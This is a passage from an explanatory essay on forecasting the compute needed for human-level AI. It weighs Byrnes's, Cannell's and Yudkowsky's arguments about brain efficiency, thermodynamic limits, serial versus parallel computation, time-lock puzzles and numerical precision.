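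Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher, argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound on the compute needed to run a human-level AGI once people have had a few years to refine the software. He starts from Carlsmith's calculation and lowers the estimate. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better figure than 10¹⁵, which seems to assume that every neuron has as many connections as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. He prefers a firing rate near 0.1 per second, and he is comfortable with one FLOP per synaptic event because a synapse and dendrite may do only some simple logic. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

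Byrnes then reduces the estimate by a further factor of perhaps 100, a step he says he is not justifying. He expects programmers who understand the brain's learning algorithms to write them directly for the chip, without simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. His figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s therefore leaves plenty of room for error, and it is close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

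Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Brain Efficiency*, accepts about 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second but denies that such a card could handle them. Graphics chips reach their advertised speed by multiplying dense grids of numbers, and a zero takes as much computation as any other entry. Connections in the cortex are sparse, and Cannell estimates that a grid covering all the possible local ones would have at least ten times as many entries as there are synapses, most of them zero. That makes 10¹⁵ entries, and processing them 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

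He adds that the card would run short of memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch stored numbers. A chip multiplying two large grids of numbers can use each number it fetches many times. But a single brain supplies only one set of neuron activities at a time, so the chip must fetch a connection's weight again for each use. At about one byte per FLOP, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s requires 10¹⁴ bytes per second. The RTX 4090 can fetch 10¹² bytes per second, so the job would take a hundred of them.

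Byrnes answers that an AGI need not store a number for every synapse. He first estimated that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which the card could read in full 100 times a second. He later became more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. The card could read that much only ten times a second and could not fit it in its 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes kept his conclusion. Cannell objects that compressed information takes more computation to look up than information stored in a larger, sparse form, which lets a system go straight to what it needs.

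The two figures measure different things. Cannell's 10¹⁷ is the compute needed to run the brain's own circuit on a graphics chip. Byrnes's final allowance for better programming is a claim about software nobody has written, so it belongs with the AGI's efficiency, not with brain compute. Even without that allowance, the same 10¹⁴ events per second require 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on a machine that computes only when a spike arrives and 10¹⁷ on one that multiplies dense matrices. Brain compute therefore depends on the machine as well as the brain. A forecaster who compares the lower figure with a graphics chip's advertised speed could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, even before allowing for better software.

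### Emulating the brain in detail

Far higher figures come from research on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings into a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 how much computation this would take at different levels of detail. According to Carlsmith, their figures run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for modelling groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for modelling the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most participants seemed to expect the necessary level of detail to fall between a network of spiking neurons, at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the metabolome, the full set of chemicals that cells process, at 10²⁵. Attendees were probably not representative of neuroscientists.

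These numbers measure the computation needed to simulate a brain at a chosen level of detail. They would be estimates of brain compute only if the brain's performance depended on that detail, and the calculations don't test whether it does. An emulation may also include more detail than the task requires. Someone who doesn't know which features of a neuron matter might copy them all to be safe, and someone who wants to preserve a particular person may care about features that don't affect how well the copy solves problems.

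More computing power would not remove that ignorance. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

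## Is the brain's software close to the best possible?

Yudkowsky's first premise is that less than 1% of the brain's compute is necessary, whatever the right figure for that compute is. He supports this mainly with an argument about what evolution has had time to perfect.

### The argument from evolution

An enzyme called ATP synthase makes most of the ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky notes that this enzyme may be close to 100% efficient, wasting almost none of the energy it converts. It is more than 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it, so it has had a long time to improve under strong selection pressure.

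Neurons evolved later than ATP synthase and, by Yudkowsky's account, are far less efficient. After a spike, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of its membrane before that stretch can carry another spike. He estimates that the brain's computation uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics allows at the brain's temperature. The software for general intelligence is much younger than neurons, so he expects evolution to have refined it even less.

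The 1% figure is a judgement, not a measurement or a calculation from these facts. When Humbali asks Eliezer how he can be so sure, Eliezer grants that a brain at the limit of computational efficiency is imaginable, but says that people learn from experience which possibilities deserve worry, and that someone who knows enough neuroscience and evolutionary biology will find this one wildly implausible. A reader without that experience can't check his answer. Even a reader who agrees that the software is unrefined can't tell from the argument whether its efficiency is 20%, 1% or 0.0001%.

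### What the half-million figure measures

The physicist Rolf Landauer published the energy minimum in 1961. Erasing a stored bit means setting it to a fixed value, say 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states cannot shrink, so the device has to make up the difference by releasing heat into its surroundings. The least heat it can release is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At a body temperature of 310 kelvins, this comes to the 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit used to calculate the energy ceiling on brain compute.

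Different computations erase different amounts of information. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply to Cannell, gives addition as an example. A machine that adds two n-bit numbers and keeps only the sum turns 2n bits into about n, so it erases about n bits. For 16-bit numbers, the minimum energy is therefore around 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

The brain uses far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. If it uses 20 watts for 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, each event takes 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough to erase about 70 million bits at the limit. Yudkowsky's factor of half a million assumes that each event does the work of about 130 erasures, and assuming more work per event would make the gap smaller. Yudkowsky's figure is within the range of 10⁵ to 10⁸ that Carlsmith reports for cells and synapses. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that most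 of the brain's computation is probably visible as information passing between synapses. He thought one would have to assume something very different to get near Landauer's limit.

All of this concerns the efficiency of the brain's hardware, whereas premise 1 is about its software. If engineers replaced every part of a brain with one that did the same job using the minimum energy, Yudkowsky's figure implies that the new brain would run on 40 microwatts, but it would still perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

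The half-million figure therefore supports premise 1 only by analogy: evolution has left neurons far from their limit, so it has probably left the brain's more recent software far from its own. This has some force if neurons waste energy because evolution has had too little time to improve them. But it has had hundreds of millions of years, and something else may be holding them back. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, also a physicist, considers the brain's computation very unlikely to be near Landauer's limit. Riedel also mentions living things that use gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits, and attributes such waste to other constraints on biology. If constraints explain the waste in neurons, it matters less that the software evolved recently.

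Constraints could also support premise 1 directly. Evolution changes animals a little at a time, and each version has to survive. If no series of small, useful steps led to a much better algorithm, evolution would not produce it, no matter how much time passed.

The brain's energy use also gives a reason to doubt premise 1. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert argues that the brain's massive energy use creates a presumption that evolution has highly optimised it for thermodynamic efficiency. His point carries over to software better than Yudkowsky's half-million figure does, because every spike uses energy. An animal whose brain did the same job with half the spikes would need less food, so natural selection favours programs that use fewer operations. But selection can only act on the variants that mutations produce. The brain's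 energy use is therefore good evidence that small changes could make few further savings, but much weaker evidence that no very different program would be more efficient.

### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the energy limits for a computer of its size. He estimates a much smaller gap than Yudkowsky does because he adds several energy requirements to Landauer's minimum.

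One is the energy needed for reliability. Landauer's minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). Cannell calculates that a switch using so little energy would be wrong about half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it would be wrong 1% of the time, and at 1 electronvolt only once in 10²⁵ operations. Reliable switching therefore takes about 50 times the minimum energy.

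Cannell also counts the energy used by wiring. He treats a wire, or the fibre of a neuron, as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and passing a bit along takes the same energy again at each tile. By this estimate, sending a bit one millimetre takes 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which is close to what wires on real chips use. At 10 bits per second each, all the brain's fibres together would use between 0.1 and 1 watt.

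Cannell also estimates the minimum power that synapses need. He thinks a synaptic event is equivalent to multiplying an incoming signal by a stored weight, with a precision of about 8 bits in the larger synapses. Synapses represent these quantities by amounts of charge rather than by digits, and he calculates that such a multiplication needs around 100,000 charge carriers to keep the noise down. This adds another 0.1 to 1 watt, bringing the total to between 0.2 and 2 watts. He assumes that the brain uses 10 watts, which on his figures is 5 to 50 times the minimum.

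Cannell's critics disputed each of these costs. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* accepts that a reliable bit takes a lot of energy to represent, but argues that a device can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers would need less than 0.32 electronvolts (16 bits at 0.02 each), while the post puts Cannell's estimate for a synapse at about 6,000 electronvolts. As for wiring, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

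Cannell replied that ordinary computers, and brains, lose all the energy in a bit when they erase it. To recover that energy, engineers would need reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and may never be practical at room temperature. He agreed that he should speak of limits for "conventional computation". That is a much weaker claim than a limit set by the second law of thermodynamics, because a new invention could overcome an engineering limit.

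Jake Cannell's figure for wiring is doubtful even as an engineering limit. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a contest in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), and one of the winners calculated the losses in 100 metres of coaxial cable. With one watt of signal going in, the cable loses about 0.9 watts as heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, or 1/200 of the lowest value in Cannell's range.

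Steven Byrnes, another winner, explained why real chips lose so much more in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and chips use the same voltage on their wires, although 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a signal. The loss rises with the square of the voltage, so a voltage nearly a thousand times too high wastes nearly a million times the energy. Byrnes thought a fix would be very hard to manufacture but not forbidden by any law of physics. The contest's organiser, who called himself a layman and had once given a talk on Cannell's view, concluded that the tile model "seems likely invalid" in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023).

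The dispute about synapses is more relevant to premise 1. In the comments on the prize announcement, one reader asked how a synapse could be near any limit when each spike releases about 10,000 molecules and moves thousands of ions, all of which the cell must pump back. Cannell answered that the synapse uses that energy to read a stored weight, multiply by it and update it, and he estimated that a chip would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do the same.

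Another reader objected that modelling a synapse, like modelling the gas in a container, may take far more computation than the synapse itself performs. The reader added that engineers can remove much of a trained artificial network with little change in its behaviour, and that the same may be true of neurons.

Cannell replied that the same complaint applies to a student's first neural network running on a graphics chip. The network may waste most of the chip's operations, but people still count them all when they describe the chip. He said that how well a system uses its operations depends on software and architecture, not hardware. This is a fair defence of his energy figures, but it also means that they have no bearing on premise 1, because even perfect neurons could run a wasteful mind, just as a perfect chip can run the student's network.

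### Evidence from vision

*Brain Efficiency* does not cover software efficiency, and a footnote also excludes the methods of thinking that people learn, such as those they use to discover theories of physics. Elsewhere Cannell has argued that the brain's software is reasonably efficient too, though in the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* he called that argument "softer and less quantitative". He expects only a little room for improvement.

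*Brain Efficiency* comes closest to offering evidence in its discussion of neural circuits, especially those for vision. The retina filters and compresses images, and Cannell thinks it does so about as well as anything could with so little energy, space and time. The first visual area of the cortex then picks out simple features. When researchers train artificial networks with similar constraints on natural images, the early layers nearly always learn similar features, and there is a mathematical theory of why such features represent images well. Cannell infers that because evolution and engineering are different kinds of search, an answer they both reach is probably close to the best.

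A reader of the essay found this argument weak. Even if brains and artificial networks are equally efficient at a task, an undiscovered third method might be far better than both. Evolution and AI researchers also did not search independently, because the researchers took the idea of neural networks from the brain. And evolution could not have found an image-processing method that used few operations in total but needed 1,000 of them in sequence, because neurons are too slow. Cannell replied that researchers had tried many other approaches, and that biology has come close to the optimum in so many other respects that we should expect the same here. The second point relies on the energy estimates his critics disputed.

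The convergence is still evidence about the early stages of vision, where the features are simple and people understand why they work. To extend it to the rest of the brain, Cannell argues that the cortex and its connected structures form a single general-purpose learning system, which learns to see only because it receives signals from the eyes. If that is right, a system that learns vision efficiently probably learns other things efficiently too. But an efficient learner can still learn an inefficient method, such as a slow way of doing long division.

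### Old learning machinery, recent intelligence

The idea of a general-purpose learning system also challenges the part of Yudkowsky's argument that relies on the software for general intelligence being recent. Cannell replies that evolution worked on the brain's wiring and learning algorithms for as long as it worked on the hardware. On this view, the learning machinery is about as old as the brain, and humans differ from other animals mostly in having more of it.

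Cannell points out that large brains evolved separately in primates, elephants and whales. The human neocortex has about 20 billion neurons, and the long-finned pilot whale's has about 37 billion. He attributes humans' greater achievements largely to language. Before language, most of what an animal learned died with it, but language let people pass on methods of thinking and improve them over generations.

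If Cannell is right, "the software for general intelligence" includes both ancient machinery for learning and the methods people learn with it, such as algebra and experimental design. Yudkowsky's argument that the software is too young for evolution to have refined it much does not apply to the learning machinery. The learned methods are at most a few thousand years old, and evolution has not refined them.

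A person's performance depends on both their brain's learning machinery and the programs it has learned. Suppose two students with the same learning machinery add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One does 99 additions. The other notices that the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and multiplies 50 by 101 to get 5,050. The second student has a much better program for this task. People keep finding such improvements in mathematics and science, which is good evidence that the learned part of human software was not the best possible before they found them. There is no sign that they have run out of improvements to find.

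A reader commenting on *Brain Efficiency* similarly argued that the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain used about as much energy as anyone's, showed that a human brain could be orders of magnitude more productive than usual. Cannell accepted that people like von Neumann can learn unusually efficient ways of calculating, but denied that the example showed a difference of that size. Either way, the example only compares humans with each other, and the gap between the best human and the best possible program could be much larger.

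### Adding 16986 and 11398

Yudkowsky's own example of a task that brains do badly is adding 16,986 and 11,398 in one's head. A computer does this sum in binary, with 16 columns of ones and zeros. In each column, it adds a digit from each number and the carry from the previous column to get a digit of the answer and a carry for the next column. A standard circuit does this with five logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one, so it takes 80 gates to get the full answer of 28,384.

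A person might take five seconds to do the sum. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform 5 × 10¹⁵ operations in that time, around 60 trillion times as many as the 80 gates. This ratio understates the gap because a single FLOP takes many gates, but it also overstates it because the brain is controlling sight, breathing and posture at the same time. If only a thousandth of the brain's activity goes into the sum, the ratio is still around 60 billion.

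Transistors are more precise than neurons, so some of the gap comes from the hardware. But Yudkowsky notes that neurons could also be wired to add 16-bit numbers exactly, and that this would be more efficient than mental arithmetic. Much of the waste therefore comes from the brain's software. Someone doing the sum has to recall facts like "8 plus 6 is 14" and keep track of the carries, using circuits that evolved for other purposes.

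Cannell limits his claim of efficiency to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. He calls the case for inefficiency "quite strong" for newer tasks, such as multiplying large numbers. The disagreement is about what this inefficiency implies for AGI. An AGI's most demanding task sets the minimum compute it needs, so a designer could use only 80 gates for sums and still need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for something else.

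### Which tasks are a fair test?

A better test would use a task that AGI must be able to do, that occupies a large part of the brain, and for which people know a good program. Few tasks meet all three conditions, partly because people tend to stop counting a task as a test of intelligence once a computer can do it perfectly with little compute, as with arithmetic or searching a list. Forecasters will overestimate the efficiency of the brain's software if they leave such tasks out, and underestimate it if they consider nothing else.

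The retina comes closest to a test of this, although it is a small part of the nervous system. Moravec estimates that a program could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations per second. The retina's efficiency is at most this figure divided by the computation the retina itself performs. The whole brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and computation is proportional to neurons, the retina performs 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. It would then be at most 0.1% to 1% efficient, as Yudkowsky would expect.

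But the brain has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses as the retina. If computation is proportional to synapses, the retina performs only 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and the same program shows only that the retina's efficiency is at most 10% to 100%. Moravec's estimate also leaves out some of what the retina does, and including it would require more calculations and raise all of these efficiency figures. So even for the part of the nervous system that Moravec considered best understood, we can't tell from this evidence whether the software is wasteful or nearly perfect.

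Science and engineering matter most to forecasts of AGI's effects. Like arithmetic, they are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, so the brain is more likely to do them inefficiently. But designing an experiment also requires memory, language and an understanding of how objects behave, and some of these abilities are old. Paul Christiano suspects that some of the brain's tasks need a lot of compute and are already done close to optimally. If that is true of one of these abilities, the minimum compute for science could be high even if human methods of reasoning are poor.

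Estimates of the total gap therefore vary with the writer's intuitions. Christiano's suggestion would put the minimum near the brain's own compute. Cannell expects modest savings. Byrnes allows a factor of perhaps 100 for better programming, though some of that comes from the chip. Yudkowsky thinks the gap is more than a factor of 100, excluding any gain from chips, and his imaginary textbook for a 1995 computer implies a factor of more than a million.

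The brain's software is probably not exactly optimal, since people often improve on their own methods and evolution's search was restricted. But a small inefficiency would barely change a forecast. If the software were 50% efficient, the lower bound on AGI's compute would be half of brain compute, and estimates of brain compute are uncertain by much more than a factor of two. Only a large inefficiency would make the lower bound useless, and the evidence from biology doesn't show whether there is one.

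## Serial speed and numerical precision

Yudkowsky's second premise is that chips perform sequential steps much faster than the brain and compute much more precisely, which is a separate reason to think that AGI could need less compute than a brain. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* treats it as obvious that a skilled enough builder who can use a billion sequential operations per second can make a general intelligence with fewer total operations than a builder limited to 100. Yudkowsky compares the brain to a spreadsheet program on a computer that runs at 100 steps per second. Such a computer might need a billion processing cores to look things up quickly enough, but that would not show that spreadsheets inherently need that much compute.

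### The 100-step rule

A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second. A few rare types, such as those bats use to echolocate, can reach 1,000.

The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that the slowness of neurons constrains theories of thought. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) explain the reasoning in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so the brain must perform these tasks in about a hundred sequential steps. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps and were much less general. In *Computational Constraints from Biology*, Feldman (1984) called the small number of sequential steps the most obvious biological constraint on models of the mind.

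The rule limits the number of sequential steps in the computation, but not the total number of operations. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations in half a second, which is an average of five trillion operations in each of a hundred steps.

The rule is also approximate, because a neuron's voltage changes continuously rather than in discrete steps. Some researchers inferred from the speed of face recognition that neurons have no time to send feedback to the neurons that influenced them. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) questioned this inference with a mathematical analysis of a memory network whose neurons influence one another. If they are right, neurons may interact more in half a second than a count of relays suggests, though still far less than the half a billion steps a fast processor could take in that time.

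People also do many things that take longer than half a second. In an hour of thinking about a problem, a person can perform 360,000 steps at 100 per second, while a processor that performs a billion steps per second can perform 3.6 trillion.

### One fast processor and many slow ones

Suppose p processors run in parallel for T steps and exchange results after each step. One processor can simulate them by performing every processor's first step in turn, then every processor's second step, and so on. It has to keep the old results until each round ends, so that every simulated processor reads the values it would have read in the original. This takes about p × T steps, plus some bookkeeping. For example, one processor would need about 100,000 steps to simulate a thousand processors running for 100 steps.

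A fast serial processor can run any program that slow parallel hardware can, using about as many operations, because it does the same work in a different order. If both machines have the same basic operations and enough memory, the minimum compute on the serial machine therefore can't be much higher than on the parallel one. It may be lower, because the serial machine can also run programs that would take too long on the parallel one.

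To keep up, the imitator has to be p times as fast as each processor it imitates. At a billion steps per second, it could keep up with ten million units that each take 100 steps per second, but the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. No single processor could do all the brain's work in time, so real chips are parallel too. The V100 graphics chip performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at roughly a billion clock ticks per second, which is about 100,000 operations per tick. It has far fewer units than a brain, but each is far faster.

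Conversely, slow processors can divide up a fast processor's work only if the parts don't have to wait for one another, and sometimes only by performing more operations. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) describes a quick parallel way to sort a list. The method assigns a processor to every pair of items, compares all the pairs at once, and then counts how many other items each one exceeds, which gives its place in the sorted list. For a million items this takes about 10¹² comparisons, whereas a good sequential method takes about 20 million. In this case the extra work is avoidable, because better parallel sorting methods exist.

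For searching a sorted list, the extra work is unavoidable. In the earlier example of a directory of a million names, halving takes 20 comparisons, each of which depends on the result of the one before. If the search must instead finish in two rounds, with all the comparisons in a round made at the same time, the best plan is to check about a thousand evenly spaced names in the first round, which narrows the search to about a thousand names, and to check all of those in the second. That takes about 2,000 comparisons, a hundred times as many as halving.

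| Rounds allowed | Comparisons needed to search a million sorted items |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | About 2,000 |
| 3 | About 300 |
| 5 | About 75 |
| 10 | About 30 |
| 20 | 20 |

The penalty shrinks quickly as the number of rounds grows, and it disappears at 20. A machine with time for a hundred steps could search the directory by halving and have 80 left. So the brain's slowness increases the compute a task needs only when the method that uses the least compute takes more sequential steps than the brain has time for.

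### A chain that no one knows how to shorten

Some tasks do need very long chains of serial steps, as far as anyone knows. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed. An ordinary code with a short key can't guarantee this delay, because a thousand computers can divide the possible keys among them and find the right one a thousand times sooner.

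Rivest and colleagues proposed a chain of squarings instead. The person making the puzzle multiplies two large secret prime numbers to get a number n. To solve it, someone takes a given starting number, squares it, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then does the same to the remainder, for a fixed number of rounds. The last remainder unlocks the message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so the rounds can't be split among several computers.

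If the puzzle takes a billion squarings, a machine that performs a million per second finishes in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A machine that performs 100 per second needs ten million seconds, or about 116 days, and adding more machines doesn't shorten the wait. Neurons would take even longer, since they would need many steps to square a number hundreds of digits long.

No one has proved that the chain can't be shortened. Rivest and colleagues say only that they know of "no obvious way" to do much of the work in parallel, apart from a little within each squaring. A small n allows an easy shortcut. If n is 77 and the starting number is 2, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, and then 4 again, so they repeat every four rounds. A billion is a multiple of four, so the billionth remainder is 9. Anyone who notices the pattern can skip nearly all the work. With a large enough n, the remainders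 take far too long to repeat for this shortcut to be useful.

The person who made the puzzle has another shortcut, because they know the two secret primes and can use them to replace the billion squarings with a few thousand multiplications. The least compute a person needs for a task therefore depends on what they know, even when the task is as simple and exactly specified as this one.

In 1999, Rivest and his colleagues set a puzzle of this kind as the lock on a time capsule at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They meant it to last about 35 years. In a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest described opening the capsule after others had solved the puzzle. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, had run the squarings on an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years. A second team needed about two months. Both had to do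 the squarings in order, but the second team had designed hardware that performed each one faster.

### Problems that seem to be inherently serial

Computer scientists have a theory of which problems are hard to speed up with parallel processors. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NC is the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n, where the number of processors grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For an input of a million items, log n (base 2) is about 20, so a method that takes (log n)² steps would take about 400.

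Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can simulate the others in turn. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC. The P-complete problems are the hardest in P to parallelise, in the sense that a fast parallel method for any one of them could be converted into one for every problem in P. An example is the circuit value problem, which is to determine whether the final output of a given circuit of logic gates is 0 or 1 for a given set of inputs. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order, since a gate's output is unknown until its inputs are known.

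Greenlaw and colleagues list a large number of P-complete problems, and nobody has found a fast parallel method for any of them. Most researchers therefore believe that NC is smaller than P and that these problems are serial. The squaring puzzle can be serial only if NC is smaller than P, but that may not be enough. Nobody has shown that the squarings are P-complete, so a fast parallel method for them might exist even if the two classes differ.

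Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that several kinds of task that matter to AI are inherently serial, including predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making a sequence of decisions whose effects build on one another, and answering mathematical questions. A school arithmetic problem, for instance, can be drawn as a network of small calculations that feed into others, much like the circuit in the circuit value problem.

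Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limitations that are especially important for comparisons with the brain. A problem can be serial in the worst case while a parallel method solves most cases in practice, and an approximate answer may be good enough and easy to find in parallel. Most human tasks are like this. Someone catching a ball doesn't calculate its exact path, and a school arithmetic problem may have only ten steps.

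AGI only has to do what people can do, so every task it must perform can be done in the number of serial steps a brain can take in the time allowed. None of these tasks requires a billion sequential steps in a minute, for example. A chip's serial speed can therefore lower the compute needed for AGI only if some of them can also be done by a method that takes more steps in sequence but fewer in total.

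The brain's design rules out some methods that a chip could use. Feldman and colleagues note that the retina sends on signals from more than a million cells, so the brain can't have a separate unit for each line that might join two of them. That would take about 5 × 10¹¹ units, several times the number of neurons in the brain. A chip could test the lines one after another with a single small program. This would require fewer parts, but the chip would still have to perform every test.

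Feldman and colleagues also point out that each neuron can send its signal to thousands of others, while a component in a conventional chip of the time rarely fed as many as six. They expected connections to be a more serious problem for artificial systems than switching speed. FLOP/s figures leave this problem out because they count only arithmetic operations, not the work of moving numbers to where the chip needs them.

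### Noise and precision

Yudkowsky also compares precise and imprecise components. A precise machine can easily imitate an imprecise one by computing a value and adding a random error, but the reverse is harder. He says this asymmetry is more difficult to picture than the one between serial and parallel work, but no less real.

A device with 4 bits of precision can distinguish 16 levels, and each extra bit doubles the number of levels. Feldman and colleagues estimated that one neuron can send another at most a few bits during a fast task. In a tenth of a second, a neuron that fires up to 200 times a second can send from 0 to 20 spikes, which is 21 possible messages, or about 4.4 bits. Noise reduces the number of bits.

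Synapses seem to have similar precision. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Tom Bartol and colleagues studied pairs of synapses in a rat's hippocampus that the same fibre had made on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair had received the same signals, so any difference between them indicated how imprecisely the cell sets a synapse's size. The pairs matched closely, and the researchers calculated from a small number of them that synapses come in at least 26 distinguishable sizes, or about 4.7 bits. In a later analysis, *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Mohammad Samavat and colleagues put the figure for this part of the hippocampus at 4.1 to 4.6 bits. These figures are for what a synapse can store, and transmission is noisier because a spike sometimes arrives and releases no chemical.

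Brains could get more precision by averaging. If many noisy neurons represent the same value and their errors are independent, the error of the average falls with the square root of the number of neurons. Halving the error gains one bit and takes four times as many neurons. Going from 4 bits to 16 therefore takes 4¹² (about 17 million) times as many. If the neurons share some of their noise, even that many won't be enough, because averaging doesn't remove shared errors.

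Averaging is a poor way to get precision from neurons. A brain could instead write the number as 16 binary digits and use separate neurons for each digit. Suppose each neuron gets its digit wrong 1% of the time. If nine neurons represent each digit and the majority decides its value, a digit is wrong about once in 80 million times. The whole number then takes 144 neurons, rather than the 17 million that averaging would need, and is wrong about once in five million times.

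That calculation assumes that the vote counter is reliable. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1956) showed that a machine can compute reliably even if all its parts, including the vote counters, are unreliable, as long as each part's error rate is low enough. The machine carries each digit on a bundle of lines and corrects errors in the bundle after every operation, before they can accumulate.

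With this method, neurons could add 16-bit numbers using a reasonable number of parts. A computer uses 80 logic gates for the sum, so nine copies of each would come to 720, plus some more for the voting. Transistors would still need fewer parts, as Yudkowsky says, but the advantage is far less than a factor of 17 million.

Noisy devices can be the better choice for rough calculations. Rahul Sarpeshkar's *Analog Versus Digital* (1998) compared circuits that represent a number by a continuous quantity, such as a voltage, with circuits that represent it by digits. An analogue circuit can add two currents by joining two wires, while a digital circuit needs several gates for every bit. But each further bit of precision requires several times more power or space in an analogue circuit, and only another column of gates in a digital one. Sarpeshkar found that analogue circuits use less power and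 space than digital circuits at low precision, but more at high precision. He suggested that the brain combines the two approaches by using many low-precision analogue units that remove noise from their signals as they compute.

A FLOP count doesn't measure a chip's advantage in numerical precision. It counts a 5-bit synaptic event and a chip's 32-bit multiplication as one operation each, although the multiplication takes far more hardware. By this count, the extra precision doesn't help a chip that imitates a synapse, and helps only when exactness makes possible a program that needs fewer operations.

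The benefit of precision is clearest in long chains of reasoning. If each step has a 1% chance of error and nothing corrects the errors, a chain of 100 steps has a 37% chance of being entirely right, and a chain of 1,000 steps has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. A chip can run billions of steps without an error, and its serial speed would be of little use if it couldn't. People partly make up for unreliable steps by writing things down and checking them, which takes extra work.

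### How much of the advantage today's AI uses

One objection is that modern AI seems to have succeeded by giving up both serial speed and precision. It runs on chips that do enormous numbers of operations in parallel, often at 8 or even 4 bits of precision, which makes it more like a brain than like the fast, exact calculator Yudkowsky describes. If these advantages were worth so much, we would expect engineers to use them.

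The objection doesn't change the minimum compute needed for AGI, but it matters for forecasts, because an advantage won't lower the first AGI's compute if that system doesn't use it. How much of these advantages today's systems leave unused is partly an empirical question.

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass all of their input through a fixed stack of layers. As Liu and colleagues explain, a single pass has the same number of sequential steps however hard the question is. If NC and P are different, as is widely believed, no such network can solve every case of an inherently serial problem in one pass, unless it grows impractically large.

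Models get round this limit by writing out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. The model runs all its layers to produce each word, then adds that word to the input for the next, so a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 words of reasoning runs 100,000 layers in sequence. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of logic gates can solve, if it writes about as many steps as the circuit has gates. In their experiments, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on repeated squaring and the circuit value problem, particularly for networks with few layers.

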